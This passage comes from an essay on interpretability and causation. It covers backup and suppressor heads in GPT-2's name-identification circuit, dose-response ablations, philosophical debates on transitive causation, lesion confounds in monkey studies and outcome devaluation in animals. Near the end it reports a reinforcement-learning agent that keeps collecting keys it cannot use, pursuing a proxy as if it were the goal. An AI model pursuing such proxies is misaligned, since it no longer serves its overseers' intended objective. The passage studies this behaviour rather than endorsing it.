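If we use the squared change in Y as a simpler version of E, B scores 3² − 0² = 9 and K scores 0² − 1² = −1. A component with no connection to the output scores 0. CoAx therefore ranks backups highest and pure suppressors lowest.

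Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact network can miss a backup completely. Their proof uses a network with the logits

z = z₀ + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w.

Here q is 1 while S is in place and 0 after it is removed, b is the backup's activation, z₀ is all other contributions, and w is the contribution S normally makes. On an ordinary run, b is 1. An irrelevant component n also has an activation of 1 but does not appear in the equation.

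1. While q is 1, the term containing b disappears, so ablating either b or n changes nothing.
2. The gradient is also 0 for both, since small changes to b have no effect either.
3. Any score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and ablation effect must therefore treat b and n alike.
4. Once q is 0, ablating b removes w from the logits, while ablating n still changes nothing.

### Finding the backups in GPT-2 small

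The IOI circuit shows how much an ordinary ablation can miss. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, and ablating the eight backups lowered it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven heads together lowered it by 1.30, about twice the 0.67 expected from adding up the effects of ablating each one separately.

Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers and checked where the eight backups placed. The table gives the chance that a ranking puts a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

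| Ranking by | State of the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Name movers ablated | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (CoAx) | Both | 0.941 |
| Correlation with the name movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |
| Attention to the right name | Intact | 0.96 |

The proof covers only information about one component at a time. The methods in the last two rows go beyond that, one by comparing heads with the name movers and the other by using what is already known about how name movers behave. Both found the backups in the intact network about as well as CoAx did, but showing that these heads actually repair anything takes an intervention.

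The 0.941 is also less precise than it looks. With only eight backups among 141 candidates, even a good ranking can put many other heads near the top. Four of CoAx's top eight heads were documented backups. Some of the other four may also help with the repair, since Wang and colleagues' list may be incomplete.

Several controls support the result. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using the 16 closest matches as S gave an average of 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. Fixing the scale of the layer norms raised CoAx's result to 0.983, so rescaling did not create the result.

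The labels might still favour CoAx, because Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by ablating the name movers. To avoid this, Gong and colleagues used only the intact network to make a second list of five heads that behave like name movers but contribute little to the output. CoAx scored 0.983 on this list, and single ablations scored 0.444.

They also tested whether the backups' response repairs the output. After ablating the name movers, they held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, which lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Doing the same to CoAx's first eight heads lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely.

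The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker, partly because nobody has labelled the backups elsewhere. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx scores with measured repair in twelve test cases, covering four kinds of heads. The two agreed in direction in eleven cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

They then ablated the four strongest induction heads in each of eight other models, including versions of Pythia, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, along with ten more heads chosen by CoAx. In all eight, this did more damage than ablating the same induction heads with ten random heads, by an average factor of 6.70. But choosing the ten heads with the best gradient-based score from the intact network gave an average factor of 6.86, so removing the main components first gave no overall advantage in these models.

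### Treating an ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the components that seem to compensate for an ablation were already opposing the main component, and that removing it releases them rather than activating dormant ones.

A single ablation can't settle this. It tests only one replacement value, so it can't distinguish a response that switches on at some point from one that grows steadily. Ahmad and colleagues therefore vary how much of the signal they remove.

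They ask a model to judge statements in pairs that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. The outcome is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus the average logit of the words for the wrong one. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, account for slightly more than half of the outcome.

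Suppose a core neuron has the value a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them. Replacing a with v amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a).

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about which of the two statements the model was given. A dose of −1 gives it the partner's value.

For example, suppose a is 6 and a′ is 2, so m is 4. If the neuron's average over many statements is also 4, mean ablation gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, which puts the neuron twice as far past the midpoint as its partner's value would. Here, zero ablation replaces the neuron's signal with an exaggerated version of the opposite signal.

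The dose also varies from prompt to prompt. In the IOI circuit, mean-ablating name mover 9.6 gave doses outside the range −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9.

### A line for each component

Ahmad and colleagues next measure how a later component's contribution depends on the dose. They set the core to a chosen dose, then replace the later component's value with its value on the partner statement, where the core has the mirror-image dose. The contribution E is how far this lowers the outcome, so a positive E means that the component supports the right verdict. They propose the law

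E(λ) = own + γ·λ,

where own and γ are fixed numbers for each component. (The fits allow own to differ between true and false statements.) If γ is negative, they call the component a counterweight, because it gives the right verdict more support as the core gives less. If γ is positive, they call it a relay, even if it also adds something of its own.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components downstream of the core, mostly single MLP neurons. The slope γ differed reliably from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for networks in general, because the team chose components that strongly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

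To test the law, they fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Beyond −1, the responses flattened and the lines no longer fit.

This is weaker support for a straight line than it may seem. The 68 components are those with a reliable slope, whatever the shape of their response. The half doses also lie between doses used in the fit, so many smooth curves would predict them well. Interpolating between the neighbouring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave even less. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not single out the straight line.

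Even a switch could pass this test. Suppose the core in the four-component example, R, can take any value between 0 and 1, and B = 1 − R when A is 1. B's contribution stays at 0 as the dose falls from 1 to 0, then rises steadily to 3 at −1. The best line through the three fitted doses is E = 1 − 1.5λ. It predicts 0.25 and 1.75 at the half doses, where the true values are 0 and 1.5, so it explains 89% of the variation there. B would look like a counterweight, although it does nothing until R has lost half its value.

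Ahmad and colleagues also report that the core affects a later component more strongly when the core's output aligns with that component's input weights. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of γ was between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models, so the connection exists before any ablation. However, the alignment does not predict whether γ is positive or negative, and it predicts a component's contribution on ordinary runs about as well as it predicts the size of γ.

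They also applied the law to the IOI circuit, with the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The lines explained a median of 97% of the variation at the fitted doses, compared with 75% for the switch B. This makes it harder to explain those seven heads as switches.

### Own and derived contributions

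The two numbers in the law distinguish the part of a component's contribution that derives from the core from the part that has other sources. At a dose of 0, the core does not distinguish between the two statements, so own is the part from other sources. The part derived from the core is γ·λ. On an ordinary run, λ is 1 and the component contributes own + γ.

The following values come from the fitted lines of three neurons, all of which count as counterweights.

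| Neuron | own | γ | Ordinary run | Core at its partner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23, neuron 8972 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | +0.017 |
| Gemma, layer 39, neuron 10085 | −0.398 | −0.047 | −0.445 | −0.351 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.188 |

The Llama neuron pushes against the right verdict on ordinary runs, and about two thirds of that push comes from the core. The Gemma neuron also pushes against the right verdict, but most of its push comes from elsewhere, so it continues when the core has its partner's value.

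The Mistral neuron contributes almost nothing on ordinary runs because its input from the core cancels the support for the right verdict that it receives by other routes. As the core's signal weakens, less of that support is cancelled, and the neuron starts to contribute. A test on the intact network would find a silent backup, but the neuron responds to the core on every run, so a silent component is not necessarily switched off.

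This example also shows that the name "counterweight" could mislead. A negative γ means only that a component's support falls as the core's signal grows. Ahmad and colleagues often describe counterweights as opposing the verdict in the intact network. The Llama and Gemma neurons do this, but the Mistral neuron doesn't oppose the right verdict at any dose between −1 and 1.

A component's own contribution may come from other components outside the core, so it is not intrinsic importance in the fourth view's sense. The split also depends on which components the core includes. The negative name mover 11.10 did not follow the law at first. When Ahmad and colleagues added the other negative name mover, 10.7, to the core, 11.10's response became nearly straight and its slope changed from −0.07 to −0.27.

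### Backups and suppressors in the same circuit

The two accounts conflict most directly over the IOI backups. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until an ablation activates them, whereas Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backups are "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model".

Gong and colleagues' own measurements suggest that backups respond gradually. They reduced the name movers' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and measured how much ablating a backup then lowered the logit difference. The average drop rose almost linearly, from 0.047 in the intact network to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104, with no sign of a threshold. "Dormant" is too strong a word for these heads, since ablating them has an effect even in the intact network.

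But the backups are not suppressors either. Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference.

| | Intact | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

The backups supported the right name before the ablation and supported it more afterward. The other heads, which include the negative name movers, worked against the right name before the ablation and stopped afterward. Each of these changes supplied about half of the heads' total repair.

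The two methods also tend to pick out different components. If we apply the CoAx score to the verdict alone and compare a component's squared contribution at doses of 1 and 0, the growth is own² − (own + γ)². For a counterweight, this is positive only if own supports the right verdict and is more than half the size of γ. Of the three neurons, only the Mistral one meets this condition, so CoAx would rank it as a backup and put the Llama and Gemma neurons near the bottom.

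*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of repair separately. The researchers ablated ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the token the model is about to predict, as the negative name movers do. Another 0.51 came from all other heads and MLP layers, and the remainder from the final layer norm.

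The 0.51 may not all come from backups, because it would include the effect of any MLP layers that suppressed the answer less, as in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. Another of Gupta and colleagues' tests suggests that backups and suppressors respond differently. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed the answer less, but the backups' contributions barely changed or fell slightly. The backups therefore seem to respond mainly to changes that other components pass on.

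A head can become more important without any change in its output. Two of Wang and colleagues' backups, 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the third name mover is in a later layer. Ablating the name movers therefore cannot alter what these two backups write. If they matter more afterwards, later parts of the network must be processing their output differently.

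The balance between repair and damage also varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after ablations that directly removed 0.5 of the logit difference. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss and slightly more. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the loss remained. The smallest model's copy-suppression heads normally lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so it had much more suppression to release.

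Backups still mattered in the largest model. In a similar experiment with a larger loss, Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their ordinary outputs, which raised the damage from 0.58 to 0.88. Yet the direct contributions of all the remaining heads, apart from the copy-suppression heads, had risen by only 0.07 in total. They suggest that opposing changes among many heads may partly cancel.

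### An experiment that would decide

The best way to tell the two accounts apart is to weaken the name movers slightly. If the backups respond to the name movers all the time, even this small change should alter the backups' contributions. If an ablation switches the backups on, their contributions should stay flat until the name movers have lost enough of their signal.

A good test would weaken all three name movers together in many small steps and measure each backup separately on individual prompts. The published results are averages over prompts. If a backup switches on at a different level of weakening for each prompt, its average response can still look like a straight line.

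The test should also include a second run with the negative name movers frozen at their ordinary values. If the backups' contributions then stopped growing, their apparent response would depend on the release of suppression. If the contributions still grew, the backups would be responding to the loss through some other mechanism.

The answer may differ from head to head. Gong and colleagues' main example of a dormant backup is head 10.6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they ablated the three name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope of −0.012 for the same head, too small to distinguish from zero. They changed two name movers instead of three and measured the total effect rather than the direct contribution, so the two results are compatible, but these results do not show that this head follows the law.

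### What each view should say about backups

A removal score near zero means only that the backup is safe to delete by itself. Under the removal view, each score should therefore come with a list of the components that were already missing when the backup was scored, as in CoAx.

Direct effects better separate backups from suppressors on an ordinary run. A fully silent backup scores zero, the partly active backups in the IOI circuit score slightly above zero, and suppressors score below zero. But these scores cannot show which silent components would take over after a failure.

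The Shapley value can credit a backup only if the backup is one of the players and some coalitions leave out the main component. The study of ten IOI heads had coalitions without the main component, but it did not include the backup as a player.

Intrinsic contributions cannot distinguish backups from other hidden components, because they all score zero. Ahmad and colleagues' intercept is more useful because it shows whether a backup can provide support of its own when the core fails.

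McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of actual causation to decide whether the original component or its replacement is responsible for an output. A fully silent backup is a cause only on runs where the main component has failed. The IOI backups are harder to classify because they add a little support for the right name even on ordinary runs.

On the sixth view, whether a silent backup matters would depend on which outcome we mean. A fully silent backup does not matter to how the network produced its answer on an ordinary run, but it can matter a great deal to whether the network would still produce that answer after damage. Someone explaining that answer can leave out the backup, but someone trying to remove the behaviour has to find it.

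## Does a component that only passes a signal on matter?

A relay is active on every run but adds nothing to what it receives. If we take the backup B out of the four-component example, removing the relay R lowers the output Y from 4 to 1, even though a plain wire could replace R. By contrast, some components influence every later step of a process, yet the result would have been the same without them.

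An ordinary removal test gives the relay a high score here and the other kind of component zero, while someone tracing the process step by step would include both. Which approach is better depends partly on whether influence carries along a chain. If one step matters to the next, and that step matters to the result, it seems natural to conclude that the first does too. Philosophers call a relation transitive if it always carries along a chain.

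### The hiker and the railway switch

Ned Hall devised a well-known counterexample. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, give equations for the story that amount to this:

- Duck = Boulder
- Dies = Boulder × (1 − Duck)

The hiker survives because he ducks, and he ducks because of the boulder. But he would have survived without the boulder, so his survival does not depend on it. He also survives if we freeze Duck at 1 and take the boulder away, so the boulder is not a cause under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition.

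Hall's other example is harder. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train reaches the station either way. Whether the flip caused the arrival depends on how we describe the route, as Halpern shows with three sets of variables.

| Variables for the route | Test | Does the train arrive? | Is the flip a cause? |
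|---|---|---|---|
| Track (left or right) | Undo the flip, with or without freezing Track | Yes | No |
| Right and Left (whether the train uses each) | Undo the flip and freeze Left at 0 | No | Yes |
| Whether each track is blocked | Undo the flip and freeze both tracks as clear | Yes | No |

If a single variable, Track, represents the train's route, the train arrives whether Track is left or right, so no test that changes Track can prevent the arrival. If each track has its own variable, the equations are Right = Flip, Left = 1 − Flip and Arrive = max(Right, Left). In the actual run, Right is 1 and Left is 0. If we undo the flip but hold Left at 0, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so the flip is a cause.

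Halpern removes the unwanted verdict by appealing to normality, as in the bodyguard case, because a train that doesn't take the left-hand track when the switch points left is less normal than what actually happened. As before, this appeal can also leave the relay without credit.

The same equations can describe the relay and the switch. Suppose A is 1 and we add a component S that copies R, so that Y depends directly on S instead of R. Then S = R, B = 1 − R, and the signal arrives if either S or B is 1. These are the switch's equations with different variable names. Any definition that uses only equations and values must therefore treat the relay and the switch alike, although many people would call the relay, but not the switch, a cause.

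The difference they have in mind may be that the signal passes through the relay, while the train never passes through the engineer's lever. This is close to Hall's idea of producing an outcome, which the equations do not represent. An attention head could be like the relay or like the lever. One head might carry a name to the output, while another only determines which of two identical copies of the name the first head reads.

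### Lewis's defence of transitivity

Lewis accepted that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, a conclusion most people find absurd. He argued that people judging these examples confuse what generally happens with what happened in the particular case. This boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved him. Crediting it with saving a life sounds wrong because boulders generally kill hikers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis thought that anyone who kept to the particular case would have to accept the boulder as a cause.

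Transitivity also fits some ordinary explanations, as when historians trace an event back through several links and hold the first one responsible. Lewis had another reason to want transitivity, because his 1973 theory used chains of dependence to handle preemption.

Other philosophers tried to save transitivity by describing the links more exactly. In an example from Douglas Ehring, Jones puts potassium salts in a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. The salts caused the purple flame and the purple flame caused the ignition, but the salts did not cause the ignition. L. A. Paul replied that the salts affected the flame's colour, while the ignition came from the flame touching the material, so the effect in the first link is not the cause in the second. Cei Maslen used contrasts to make a similar point. The salts made the flame purple instead of yellow, but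 the ignition required a flame instead of no flame.

These replies are useful for networks, where one component may change a feature of another's output that no later component uses. They don't help with the boulder case, because the boulder causes the hiker to duck and that same event causes the hiker to survive.

Hall first kept transitivity by giving up the principle that dependence is enough for causation, and later changed his mind. Halpern and Pearl report that, on his account, production is transitive and dependence is not. Beckers and Vennekens explain the failures of transitivity by a principle of asymmetry, on which an event is a cause only if its absence would not also have been a cause of the same effect. The hiker survives with or without the boulder, so it would be odd to credit both the boulder and its absence with the hiker's survival.

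They also propose a new rule for chains, that if C affects D and D affects E, then C is a cause of E exactly when E depends on C. On Lewis's theory, adding S between R and Y in the relay makes R a cause, because S supplies the missing link. But the new rule, applied literally, implies that adding S stops R from being a cause, because Y does not depend on R.

Lewis's defence is hard to refute as an account of the word "cause", but it is little help in choosing components. Almost every early component in a network affects some later component that affects the output, so a transitive relation would count nearly all of them as causes. Freezing also handles the relay and its backup without assuming transitivity, which removes much of the original reason for assuming it.

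### When dependence does carry along a chain

People rarely notice these failures because most everyday chains are well behaved. Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, asks what makes them so. Suppose that X₂ depends on X₁, and X₃, whose actual value is x₃, depends on X₂. Then X₃ depends on X₁ if there are values x₁′, x₂′ and x₃′ such that:

1. Setting X₁ to x₁′ gives X₂ = x₂′.
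2. Setting X₁ to x₁′ and X₂ to x₂′ gives X₃ = x₃′.
3. x₃′ differs from x₃.

Halpern proves that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, but they nearly restate the conclusion. X₂ would have taken the value x₂′ anyway, so together they require only that some change to X₁ changes X₃.

Special cases are more informative. In one, every variable has a default value that represents nothing happening. If a billiards player does not shoot, the first ball stays still, and if the first ball stays still, so does the second. The shot therefore matters to the second ball. Another special case, which Mueller also describes, has two requirements:

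- Every value of X₂ results from some value of X₁.
- X₂ lies on every causal path from X₁ to X₃.

These are enough because some value of X₂ would change X₃, we can choose a value of X₁ that produces that value of X₂, and X₁ has no other route by which it could undo the change.

Halpern's two counterexamples each break one requirement. In the first, a dog bites a bomber's right hand, so he presses the button with his left. The explosion depends on someone pressing the button, but he would have pressed it whether or not the dog bit him. In the second, a doctor treats Billy on Monday, so another doctor does not treat him on Tuesday. Two doses would have killed Billy, so his survival depends on Tuesday's doctor doing nothing. But without Monday's dose, a dose on Tuesday would have been harmless. Monday's treatment affects Billy's survival both through Tuesday's doctor and by a second, direct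 path.

A pure relay always meets the requirement about values, because it can take any value that its source can. Therefore, only a bypass can stop dependence from carrying through it. In the chain from R through S to Y, dependence does not carry through S because R also affects Y through the backup, B. Without B, S would lie on the only path from R to Y, and Y would depend on R.

### Chains inside a neural network

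Mueller argues that dependence in neural networks will usually not be transitive. So many neurons feed into a given neuron B that a single earlier neuron A is unlikely to determine B's value alone. A can also affect a later neuron C through paths that bypass B. If B's layer has n neurons, there are n paths through that layer from A to C, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Mueller therefore expects transitivity only where B is a bottleneck that all the information must pass through, and sees no reason to expect neurons, attention heads or sparse autoencoder features to be bottlenecks.

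The argument about paths is the better of the two. Halpern's conditions apply to a single occasion, when all the other neurons have definite inputs, so any setting of A gives B some value, and A does not have to determine B by itself. But bypasses are unavoidable in a transformer, because whatever a head writes to the residual stream can reach the output without passing through any particular later head.

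A bypass makes it possible for effects to cancel, but exact cancellation should be rare because activations vary continuously. Changing an early component will therefore usually change the logits at least slightly. The more realistic danger is that A strongly affects B and B strongly affects the answer, but A's effect on the answer is too small for a method to keep A. Mueller does not measure how often this happens.

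A search can therefore miss part of a mechanism, as one did in Pythia 70M, a small language model. In 2024, Marks and colleagues extracted a circuit of sparse autoencoder features for continuing numbered lists, where the model predicts "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. The circuit combined a mechanism that copied earlier elements of the list with one that promoted the next item in a sequence. The second mechanism began at an attention feature in layer 3 with nothing leading into it, so the circuit did not explain how the model recognised a sequence.

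Mueller ran the same method again with one change. Instead of scoring features by their effect on the difference between two possible next tokens, he scored them by their effect on the activation of that layer 3 feature. The new circuit contained features and connections that were missing from the original:

- In layer 0, features responded to particular numbers.
- In layer 1, features responded to series of numbers in any order.
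- In layer 2, features responded to increasing series.

A parallel chain began with features for all commas and narrowed to commas within lists of numbers. The results also suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers rather than to ordered lists in general.

This case covers only one feature in a very small model, and Mueller labelled the features by hand. The new circuit also included features for citations in a particular format, which may reflect the test texts more than the way the model continues a sequence. Mueller therefore recommends searching with more varied data and testing the explanation on data that differ from the search data in controlled ways. Still, the result shows that an output-based search can find a component and miss what it is built from. To learn how a signal arose, a researcher has to make the intermediate component the target of the search.

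### Fibres of passage

Neuroscientists faced a related problem when they removed parts of the brain. A region contains nerve cells, but it may also contain fibres that pass through it to connect other regions. A lesion that destroys both can make the region look responsible for functions that other regions perform.

The best-documented case concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes. Monkeys without it did badly at reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two objects hides food and then must adjust when the food moves to the other. Many researchers concluded that the region suppresses outdated responses, but surgeons had removed the tissue by suction, which can also cut nearby fibres.

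In *Prefrontal mechanisms of behavioral flexibility, emotion regulation and value updating* (2013), Rudebeck, Saunders and colleagues instead injected chemicals that kill nerve cells but spare the fibres. They gave seven macaques these lesions, which destroyed an average of 77% of the region, and left twelve intact. They compared both groups with three macaques from earlier experiments that had suction lesions of similar extent, and with those animals' ten controls.

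Each monkey learned one pair of objects and then went through nine reversals. To pass each stage, it had to choose correctly on 28 of 30 trials one day and at least 24 of 30 the next. All the groups learned the original pair at a similar rate. The monkeys with chemical lesions adjusted to the reversals as quickly as the intact ones, while those with suction lesions made many more errors.

The researchers also measured how long the monkeys hesitated before reaching past a toy snake for food, and whether they avoided objects linked to a food they had just eaten their fill of.

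| Lesion | Monkeys | Reversal learning | Fear of the snake | Choices after eating their fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, whole region | 7 | Normal | Normal | Impaired |
| Suction, whole region | 3 | Impaired | Reduced in earlier work | Impaired |
| Suction, 3 mm strip at the back | 3 | Impaired | Reduced | Not tested |

The last column matters because a normal result could mean that the chemicals had not destroyed enough tissue. Both kinds of lesion impaired these choices to a similar degree, so the chemical lesions were effective. Rudebeck and colleagues also considered whether this task is just more sensitive to damage. They point out that lesions in a neighbouring region impair reversal learning but not choices after a full meal, which is the opposite pattern.

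Removing the narrow strip also tested the explanation, because the strip is a small part of the region but many fibres pass through it. Removing it reproduced the problems with reversals and fear. The strip also contained nerve cells, so the experiment does not rule out that the deficit comes from losing fibres and cells together, although losing the cells alone was not enough to cause it.

Later studies looked for the fibres and the regions they serve. In *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024) used suction to remove this region from one side of the brain in three macaques. They then stained the tissue for an enzyme that marks fibres carrying the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Staining was weaker on the damaged side in the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex, another frontal region. It was unchanged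 in the striatum, which gets most of its acetylcholine from local cells. This is good evidence that suction cuts passing fibres. It does not show that losing these fibres causes the deficit, because Eldridge and colleagues did not test behaviour.

Sallet, Noonan and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function*, found that grey matter increased in some frontal areas as nine macaques learned reversals, and that suction lesions in two other macaques altered several of those areas. Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, used ultrasound to briefly disrupt three other places: the dorsomedial frontal cortex, the thalamus and the hippocampus. Disrupting each one impaired performance on a reversal task in a different way.

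The orbitofrontal cortex still plays a part in some reversals. Chemical lesions of the region impair them in rats and marmosets. In *Distinct roles of monkey OFC-subcortical pathways in adaptive behavior*, Oyama, Majima and colleagues (2024) temporarily silenced the region in two macaques. This did not affect simple reversals, but the monkeys adjusted more slowly when the researchers reversed the order of values among five pictures worth one to five drops of juice. The suction experiments had therefore led researchers to attribute too general a function to the region.

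### Removing a write or cutting the channel

In a transformer, the passing signal is everything that other components have written to the residual stream. Removing only what one attention head writes leaves that signal intact, much like a brain lesion that spares the fibres passing through. Replacing the stream's whole state removes that signal too, as removing brain tissue by suction also removes those fibres.

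Suppose the stream contains p + h, where h is what the head writes and p is everything else. Let p = 3 and h = 1, let the output equal their sum, and use 0 as the baseline for both. The table shows how far the output falls after each intervention, for this head and for an idle head that writes nothing.

| What we replace | Head writes 1 | Head writes 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The head's write, h | 1 | 0 |
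| The passing signal, p | 3 | 3 |
| The whole state, p + h | 4 | 3 |

Replacing the whole state and crediting the head with the result would give the idle head a score of 3. In a real network, the first two falls need not add up to the third, because later layers may respond to combinations of p and h.

The problem is most obvious if we replace the state at every position with the states from another prompt of the same length. The later layers then receive the same input as on the other prompt, so the model gives that prompt's output. This happens at every layer, even one that adds nothing to the stream, so we can't infer what a layer does from the size of the effect. Replacing the state at a single position is more informative, because it can show that the stream carries the relevant information at that position and depth, but not which component put it there.

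The monkey experiments suggest several controls:

- **Replace the write and the passing signal separately.** To replace only the passing signal, we change the incoming state but freeze the head's write at its original value.
- **Check that the removal works.** If removing a write changes nothing, the same removal should still affect a task that is known to need the head, just as the chemical lesions affected choices after a full meal.
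- **Cut the channel somewhere else.** If replacing the state at a nearby layer has the same effect, the effect does not point to this head. The strip lesion served a similar purpose.

Signals passing through a component do not always spoil an experiment. *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques, notes that damage to white matter may not affect the conclusion if the fibres mostly lead to the region under study. Similarly, replacing the whole state does little harm to the conclusion if nothing else in it affects the behaviour.

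These controls separate a head's output from the other signals around it, but they do not show whether the head computed that output or copied it. A head that copies a name from one position to another still has its own output, and removing that output stops the copy. To test whether the head only passes a signal on, we can vary the information at its source and check that the head's output changes to match. We can then replace the head with a fixed copying rule. If the network behaves the same on new prompts, it needed the head only to carry the signal.

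A positive slope in Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments would not settle whether pure relays matter, because the components they call relays may also add something of their own. A structure-preserving intervention changes only what a component adds, so it would change nothing in a component that only passes a signal on.

### Editing at a relay

A relay that computes nothing can still be a good place to edit a network. If the signal has no other route, controlling the relay controls everything downstream that depends on the signal, and an editor doesn't need to know how the signal arose.

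When a relay has a bypass, the result of editing the relay depends on the direction of the edit. In the four-component example, setting R to 0 doesn't stop the signal because B takes over. But when x is 0 and c is 1, there is no signal and Y is 1, and setting R to 1 raises Y to 4. Editing R can therefore switch the behaviour on but not off, so an editor needs to test the same change that the edit will make.

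Silencing a relay can also have a more selective effect than silencing its source. Oyama and colleagues separately silenced two sets of connections from the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys. Silencing those to the caudate nucleus impaired the monkeys' ability to update values from experience, while silencing those to the thalamus impaired their ability to infer values they had not yet experienced. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex itself had impaired both abilities.

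A wide bottleneck has the opposite risk. The whole residual state is the one place Mueller identifies that all the information must pass through, but an edit there can disturb every behaviour that uses the stream. To change one behaviour, an editor needs a narrow relay that carries little else, and has to check the other behaviours that use it.

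## Is a goal pursued for itself or for what it leads to?

A goal can matter to an agent because of what it leads to. One of the two dispatchers described earlier hurries train B only to protect the connection with train C, while the other does it for B's passengers. We can tell them apart by cancelling train C. The first dispatcher should then stop hurrying B, and the second should carry on.

In the removal test for goals, we take away the reason something was useful and see whether the agent still pursues it. If the agent stops, the thing was a means. If the agent continues, the result is harder to interpret. For example, a third dispatcher who has phoned the platform about B every morning for twenty years may phone again today out of habit.

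### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists have studied this problem in animals since the 1980s, when Adams and Dickinson began to use a method called outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams, which had three stages:

1. Animals learned a simple task, such as pressing a lever for food.
2. Researchers paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so the animals came to dislike it.
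3. The animals returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, and the researchers measured how much they pressed.

Experimenters withhold the food in the last stage because otherwise the animals could learn directly that pressing the lever now brings something unpleasant. Without the food, they can only combine two things they already know, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad.

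The devaluation made animals with moderate training press less. After much longer training, it no longer affected their pressing, a result that later studies replicated, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*.

*Place vs. Response Learning* explains that psychologists usually classify pressing that continues after devaluation as a habit, an automatic response to the situation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes habits as actions performed without the goal in mind, even if they once served it. The simple version of the removal test would instead suggest that the overtrained animals value pressing for its own sake.

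Suppose the food is worth 1 before the devaluation and −1 afterwards. An agent that works out what pressing leads to calculates a value of −1 and stops. Another agent may have stored a value of 1 for pressing itself, based on past rewards, and will keep pressing until new experience changes that value. The stored value came entirely from the food, although the food no longer affects it.

Pursuit can also continue because the removal was incomplete. An animal that still likes the food somewhat has a good reason to keep pressing the lever. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that inadequate devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits.

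*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes an experiment that controlled for how full the mice were. Before one test, mice could drink their fill of the flavour they had earned by pressing, and before another they got a different flavour. They drank similar amounts each time, so fullness alone could not explain a difference in pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned.

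### Keys and chests

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues reported a similar experiment with artificial agents. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, to train an agent to move through mazes containing keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening a chest, and each opening used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so it always made sense to collect every key.

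In the test mazes, keys outnumbered chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use, as if keys had become a goal in themselves.

Unlike a rat's habit, the agent's behavior could not be a fixed series of moves, because the mazes varied and it had to find keys in new places. That makes it more natural to say that it pursued keys. But in training, collecting keys without limit earned the same rewards as collecting only as many as there were chests to open, so the agent had no occasion to learn when to stop.

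Korsgaard's distinction between ends and sources of value applies here. The agent may have come to pursue keys as an end, but only because keys had led to chests.

### A key with no door

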